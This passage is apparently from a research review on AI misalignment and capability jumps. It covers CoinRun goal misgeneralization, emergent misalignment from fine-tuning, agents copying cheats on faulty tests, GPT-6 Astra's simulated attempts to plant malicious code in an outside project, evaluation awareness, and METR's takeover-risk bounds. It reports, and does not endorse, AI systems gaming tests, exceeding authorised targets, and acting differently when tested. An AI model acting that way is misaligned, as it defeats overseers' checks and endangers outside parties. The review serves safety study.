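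Each sum runs over all the candidate rewards or rules, and η is the weight given to each candidate in advance. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if reward is low and the first explanation fits better on average. The second explanation would fit an agent that just bumps into walls.

The same thing happened in mazes. When an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the team made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were worthless.

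In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that seeks the coin behaves exactly like one that just heads right, so no number of tests on those levels could distinguish them. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but someone first had to realise that the coin's position needed to vary.

These agents were no more skilled in the new levels than in the old ones, so the experiments don't test what happens when ability grows. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that a system that plans with a biased idea of what earns reward could pursue the wrong thing more effectively as its understanding of the world improves. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition from RL to any kind of learning, and adds the condition that the system was capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

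### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a language model on a narrow set of flawed examples can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they used 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

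*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. This suggests the models learned something about the intent behind the answers, since the flaws alone did not produce the effect.

*Persona Features* reproduced the effect with bad advice in other fields, which caused more misalignment than the insecure code. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. This is a problem for developers because subtle errors are the most likely to be missed when they filter training data.

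*Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies for misalignment can leave it in place but visible only in certain contexts. With GPT-4o, adding a code template to an ordinary question raised the rate of misaligned answers, so a test that used only the plain questions would have underestimated the problem.

Developers can accidentally do something similar to training a model on flawed code if the model learns to reward hack, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. In November 2025 Anthropic reported misalignment that emerged from reward hacking in its production reinforcement learning. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites this work alongside three other studies in which reward hacking on some tasks spread to unrelated ones. Vaid's experiments test whether cheating can spread among AI agents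 when no training takes place.

### Agents that copy a cheat

Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated, for example by writing code that simply returned the answer the faulty test expected.

He then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which automatically marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

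The agents cheated partly because they took acceptance as permission. When one sentence told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. But a cheat also shows other agents a method that works. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

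The effect was mostly short-lived. When the same conversation moved on to a second problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat broke the rule there too, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, planted the first cheat in most of them, and used only programming problems with a faulty test. Susceptibility doesn't seem to depend simply on ability. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in the old GPT-4.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases. Testing agents alone, which gave a cheating rate of 7%, was a very poor guide to what the same model would do in a team.

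### The argument that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities do, which is the reverse of Soares's view. Byrnes summarises the argument in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and attributes it to Pope as well. Knowing what people want is usually much easier than working out how to achieve it. Someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. If developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences will therefore cover many things that neither the AI nor anyone else can do yet. When in doubt, the AI can ask a person or act cautiously.

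This argument works well against the CoinRun example, because that agent had no way to learn what its designers wanted, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. It works less well against emergent misalignment, because GPT-4o presumably had the same knowledge of which answers people would object to after the extra training, and it gave those answers anyway.

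Byrnes thinks the two sides are assuming different amounts of supervision. If people take part in nearly every step, they can say what they want each time a discovery opens up new options, and Millidge's argument works well. Byrnes accepts that people were using AI this way when he wrote, in January 2025. He doubts that this will last, because an AI that makes research ten times as productive would have to make discoveries and build on them largely alone. Its motives would then have to survive repeated changes in its ideas and options, with nobody correcting them.

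He considers two other grounds for optimism. An AI's good motives might persist while it learns on its own. He thinks this is neither likely by default nor hopeless. Developers might also explicitly build in the right motive, but he says there is no precedent for how such a motive would hold up, and he leans towards pessimism.

A commenter replied that developers give models a far more detailed account of what they want than humans got from evolution, and that gradual progress lets developers correct mistakes with each generation of models. Byrnes answered that no model had yet begun the open-ended learning he has in mind, so the good behaviour of existing models can't settle the question. Like Soares's position, this gives present-day evidence very little weight. But Byrnes is more specific about what would give it weight, and his claim should become testable as AI agents do more research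 with less supervision.

### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

Behavioural results for the newest models depend heavily on the test. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model never went beyond its authorised target in one hacking test, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond it 48% of the time. A few weeks later, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that Astra had behaved worse than earlier OpenAI models in a different test.

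OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the first test. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, in which a model has to capture a hidden piece of text called a flag, and planted a second flag in a nearby service that was not part of the task. Taking the second flag required real effort. No instruction explicitly ruled it out, but a well-aligned model should still have left it alone. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the planted service in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs.

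*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports the AISI test. Each run began with a hacking task and usually a long summary of failed attempts to solve it. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack but didn't mention the internet, which seemed to be available by accident. Another AI model made up the results of every command, so nothing real was at risk. In the worst runs, Astra found an open-source project that the target apparently used, created a fake identity, and tried to get malicious code into the project.

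| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Off-limits target | A service planted inside the test | An outside software project, simulated |
| What the figures count | Substantial attacks on the service | Attempts to deliver malicious code |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% or 55.4% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29% |

Both teams turned off safeguards that would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, so the figures don't show how often it would happen in normal use. The two teams' figures also don't contradict each other. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and Astra may have learned to leave a test's own systems alone without learning the same restraint towards outsiders.

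Wording made a large difference. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most in early testing and added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

Astra also partly did what Millidge's argument recommends. In the same ten scenarios, it asked for permission in 82% of runs, while the earlier models never asked. The reply was always an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Asking did not work as a safeguard in those runs, because no person had answered.

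Greater skill may explain part of the increase from Sol to Astra. Delivering the code required getting past several obstacles, and many runs ended when a model couldn't create an account. Suppose two models both attempt an attack in 40% of runs, but the weaker one reaches the last stage in 15% of its attempts and the stronger one in 72.5%. They would then reach it in 6% and 29% of all runs, which are the figures for Sol and Astra, even though both are equally inclined to attack. Astra took more unsanctioned actions in general, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. Still, the example shows how an ordinary improvement in ability can make a tendency that looked harmless dangerous.

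On broader tests, Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In simulated office work without extra instructions about when to ask for approval, 3.4% of Astra's runs ended badly, compared with 18.8% of Sol's. Astra seems to be better aligned than Sol on average but worse in at least one kind of situation, and a single overall score would not show this.

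### When the model recognises the test

All of these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption even when the test is well chosen. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran tests of deception and sabotage. At high reasoning effort, the rate in those tests was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

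How much this matters depends on what the model does when it recognises a test. Let a be the share of runs in which it does, m its rate of misbehaviour when it takes the situation for real, and t its rate when it recognises the test:

measured rate = (1 − a) × m + a × t

If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, its true rate of misbehaviour is the measured rate divided by the share of tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 50% of tests, the true rate is twice the measured one. If it recognises 99%, the true rate is a hundred times as high. Moderate test awareness therefore makes the measured rate only moderately too low, provided the model is no better at recognising the tests most likely to make it misbehave.

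In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra were as prone to falsifying data as Sol when it did not recognise a test, it would have had to recognise about 99.5% of the runs as tests and falsify nothing in those runs. Its written reasoning mentioned being tested far less often than that. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

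OpenAI also compared the two models on just the coding tasks where neither mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, a slightly larger reduction than the 53% across all the tasks. This is decent evidence that stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra sometimes justified its attacks in AISI's test by arguing that the target was simulated, which was true. If it attacks only when it knows that nobody can be hurt, 29% overestimates how often it would attack real targets. Souly and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the attacks, because Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real. Some of its evidence that targets were simulated was also wrong, as when it called a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters.

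AISI found out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of an earlier, less realistic version of its test. If doubts about whether the setting was real were the main cause, a more realistic version should have lowered that rate. But AISI also gave the newer version more turns, which may have let more attacks run to the end. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI left Astra out of one comparison because the model was too aware of the simulation for the results to be trusted. As AI systems become harder to oversee, it is getting harder to tell which of these explanations is right.

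### What a jump in capability would add

None of the failures described here required a sudden gain in ability. The CoinRun agent met a new kind of level, GPT-4o received a small amount of bad training data, and Vaid's agents saw what their teammates had done. These things also happen during gradual progress. Evaluation awareness has also risen from one release to the next.

Soares argues that alignment will fail as an AI's competence spreads to more fields. Astra is a partial test of this, because it was far more capable than Sol in several fields yet behaved better on most measures. This is some evidence against the idea that any large gain in ability breaks alignment. But OpenAI had also changed its alignment training, from the pretraining data to the grading in RL, so Astra is evidence that a developer can keep a model aligned through a gain of that size when the developer produces the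 gain by training a new model. Soares and Byrnes worry more about a system that becomes more capable through its own discoveries between rounds of training.

A sudden jump in capability would also remove the chance to learn from a weaker model's mistakes. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during a test in July, and the company built its planted-flag test in response. Sol failed that test about half the time, and Astra, released in September, passed every run. This sequence depended on the bad behaviour appearing first in a model whose attacks people could contain.

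## How testing programmes allow for jumps

A developer can test only the models it already has, so any claim about the next one is an extrapolation. METR made its extrapolation unusually explicit in a November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It concluded that, if trends held, anything OpenAI might build in the following six months was very unlikely to lead to an AI takeover.

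### METR's six-month bound

METR looked for two abilities that it thinks a takeover would probably require. One is the ability to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or to set off an explosion in AI progress some other way. The other is "rogue replication", in which an AI acquires the resources to run independently of people and prevents them from shutting it down.

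METR first checked that the model fitted the historical trend. Its 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which fell between the predictions from seven-month and four-month doubling times. METR also looked for ways it could have badly underestimated the model. When it counted successful cheating as success and dropped seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, a level METR still considered far from worrying.

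METR then calculated an upper bound on future horizons. It resampled its data many times, and each resample gave an estimate of the model's horizon and of the growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR projected forward from each pair of estimates, starting 60 days in the past because OpenAI might have been using a similar model internally for that long. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date as the worst case, which reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours.

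Finally, METR asked whether a 20-hour horizon would be enough for either danger, and thought it would not. Such a model would still be unreliable, with an 80% horizon only about a quarter as long. Speeding up research tenfold would require almost complete automation, because checking and correcting AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. In real settings, models that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

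The second step assumes that growth will stay within the range of past rates, and the third assumes that real-world performance will keep trailing benchmark scores. METR acknowledged that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute could break the trend. Its main protection against this was a set of assurances from OpenAI, which METR did not independently verify. One was that the results were in line with the increase in training compute.

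An earlier version of the argument excluded jumps by definition. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further "incremental development", defined as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, was unlikely to be dangerous. The conclusion didn't cover larger gains, so a model that made one would not have contradicted it. METR recognised the circularity and switched to a fixed period of six months.

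Anthropic's Opus 4.6 soon came close to the bound, with a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, two months before the date of METR's worst case. This doesn't refute the bound, which was for OpenAI's models, and METR measured Opus 4.6 on a newer set of tasks. Still, the result suggests that the worst case was less extreme than it sounded. The first of the two dangers also came closer quickly. About a year after the report, Cotra roughly estimated that AI had made Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast. Her estimate doesn't contradict a six-month forecast, but it suggests how soon such a forecast can go out of date.

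### How wide a margin would have to be

METR's worst case was about five times the horizon it had measured. The trend alone accounts for only part of that. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, the figure that AISI calculated from METR's 80% horizons, six months of progress multiplies a horizon by:

2^(6/4.2) ≈ 2.7

The rest of the fivefold allowance covers errors in the measured horizon and growth rate, as well as the 60 days of possible internal use, and none of it is specifically for a jump.

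If the next model arrived seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did on Epoch AI's cyber index, that would add a factor of 2^(7/4.2), or about 3.2. A bound that covered both the trend and the jump would be 2^(13/4.2), or about 8.5, times the current level. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that is 23 hours, above the 20 hours that METR had considered.

| Doubling time | Six months of trend | A model seven months ahead | Both | Bound for a 2.7-hour horizon |
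|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2 times | 3.6 times | 10 hours |
| 4.2 months | 2.7 times | 3.2 times | 8.5 times | 23 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 3.8 times | 12 times | 33 hours |

This example is only illustrative, because the seven-month figure comes from a different index and Mythos Preview was much closer to the trend on ordinary software tasks. It still shows that a jump equal to the same number of months of progress needs a wider margin when progress is faster.

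A margin of 8.5 times would also cover a slope change that cut the doubling time to 2.1 months for the whole half-year, because that would multiply the horizon by about 7.2. It would not cover the faster growth and the seven-month jump together, which would require a factor of about 23. But if no jump came, an alarm set 8.5 times below the dangerous level would go off 13 months before the old trend reached that level. A developer that took the alarm seriously might spend much of that time restricting a model that was still harmless.

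### When developers test

Early safety policies tried to limit how far a model could advance between tests. A 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment if six months had passed since the last one or if "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown more than fourfold. Google's first framework, also from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

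A compute trigger makes sense if ability rises smoothly with compute, and it protects against surprises from a training run much larger than the last. It protects less well against surprises from a new method, because the developer has to estimate how much extra compute would produce the same gain before it can tell whether the trigger applies. The developer may not know that until it has tested the model.

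Later policies rely more on regular reviews and the developer's judgement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* says the company intends to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, and also to evaluate any of them that might show an exceptional increase in capability over earlier models. The second provision addresses jumps directly, but only if someone suspects one early enough to order the tests. The framework's "early warning evaluations" have alert thresholds below each critical capability level. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that it applies safety measures before models reach those levels. In April 2026, version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" in some fields.

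GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that it judges could add significant risk. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps these reports as a main part of the policy. If capability doubled every 4.2 months, it would grow 2.7-fold in six months, the longest gap allowed between reports, even without a jump.

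Outside review takes more time. METR's review of the August report's section on automated research covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but was not published until 5 November. On the same trend, capability would have grown about 1.8-fold between those dates. METR (2026) nevertheless considers periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than testing single models at release. That is reasonable, since a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it.

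Testing intermediate checkpoints can shorten the delay if the tests keep up with changes to the model. METR got an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another three days later. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second was final, but warned the next day that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Results from the first checkpoint would have been an uncertain guide to the finished model, because performance can change between checkpoints. AISI later found, for example, that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did much better than an older one.

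A warning during development can lead to action. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it had paused parts of Astra's development after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. The discovery came late by the standards of a six-month bound, but this was much better than finding out after release.

Policies also have to cover alarms that come too late. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce interim risk to an acceptable level if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 of the policy dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary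 for flexibility. Flexibility may help a company respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but it also means outsiders can't count on a particular response to a sudden jump.

### Room for later improvement

A model can become more capable after testing without another large training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompting, access to tools, and choosing the best of several answers. They compared the techniques by estimating how much additional training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

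A compute trigger needs an extra margin because new techniques can improve a model after it has been tested. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase in compute and someone then finds a technique worth another fivefold increase, the model in use could perform as if it had been trained with 4 × 5 = 20 times as much compute as the last one tested. The gains vary widely between tasks, so the developer can't use the same margin for every danger. It also can't recall a technique that outsiders discover, and if it has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model either.

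Testers can reduce this uncertainty by trying likely improvements themselves. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget at the time, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's own Codex software, which did worse than METR's standard setup. These results suggest that the model was unlikely to be much more capable than it appeared in testing, though METR couldn't test techniques that nobody had invented.

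Testers can tolerate poor elicitation when models are far below a dangerous level. An Anthropic employee defended one of the company's early assessments this way, conceding that the tests had brought out much less than the model's full ability but arguing that the model was far enough below the thresholds to make up for it. That argument is harder to make now. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated.

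### When risk is low because ability is limited

In October 2026, METR's staff considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

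Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

The reason for the verdict matters as much as the verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being seriously misaligned, a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries:

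0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.05%

If a jump raises the chance that the model is capable enough to 60%, the risk increases 30-fold, from 0.05% to 1.5%, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are no worse. Another developer might start with the same 0.05% risk because its safeguards almost always work, although its model already has a 60% chance of being capable enough. A rise to 100% would then increase the risk by only two-thirds, unless the jump also helped the model defeat the safeguards. Limited ability is a good reason to consider a particular model safe, but a jump would undermine that reason before any other.

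METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that the evidence included a small staff survey and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It accepted it because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. A lack of such reports helps in judging a model that has been public for months, but it can't give early warning about a new one.

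Anthropic's reports also extrapolate from earlier models to later ones. According to METR (2025), the company's first pilot report, on sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, extended its conclusion to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one argument that the newer ones have no severe, widespread misalignment that the company has missed. It lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A sudden change in tendencies would undermine the argument from earlier models, while METR's reason for agreeing with the pilot report depends on capabilities not changing suddenly.

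### Whether any margin is enough

Critics of this approach hold that no margin covers a true discontinuity. To choose a margin, a developer has to assume a largest plausible jump, and it can't estimate that from past models if the next jump has a different cause. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to bound risk confidently even over a period of months. Her concern is broader than jumps, since she also points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control.

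Defenders hold that developers can widen their margins as they measure departures from the trend. METR described similar plans in 2025, saying it wanted to consider a wider range of uncertainty and work with developers to detect breaks early. By September 2026 it was also using much broader evidence. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member, and ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Such broad evidence could reveal a jump like GPT-6 Astra's, which barely showed on one overall index, but most of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from the developer.

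Suppose a developer using the defenders' method has measured 20 releases and sets its margin to cover the largest departure among them. If later departures follow the same pattern, the next release has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding that margin. The chance that at least one of the next ten will exceed it is 1 in 3, because the largest of the 30 departures is equally likely to come from any release. Soares argues that the pattern will not be stable, but even if it is, the developer should expect to widen its margin again, and the calculation puts no limit on how large the next record departure might be.

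The defenders have the better case for jumps like those seen so far, which have equalled months of progress. A developer could allow for these, knowing what it would give up. For a jump with no precedent, the critics are right that a margin based on past models is not guaranteed to be wide enough. Widening a margin also requires room below the dangerous level, and little may be left for GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills or for automated research at Anthropic. If so, a wider margin would only show that the warning should have come earlier.
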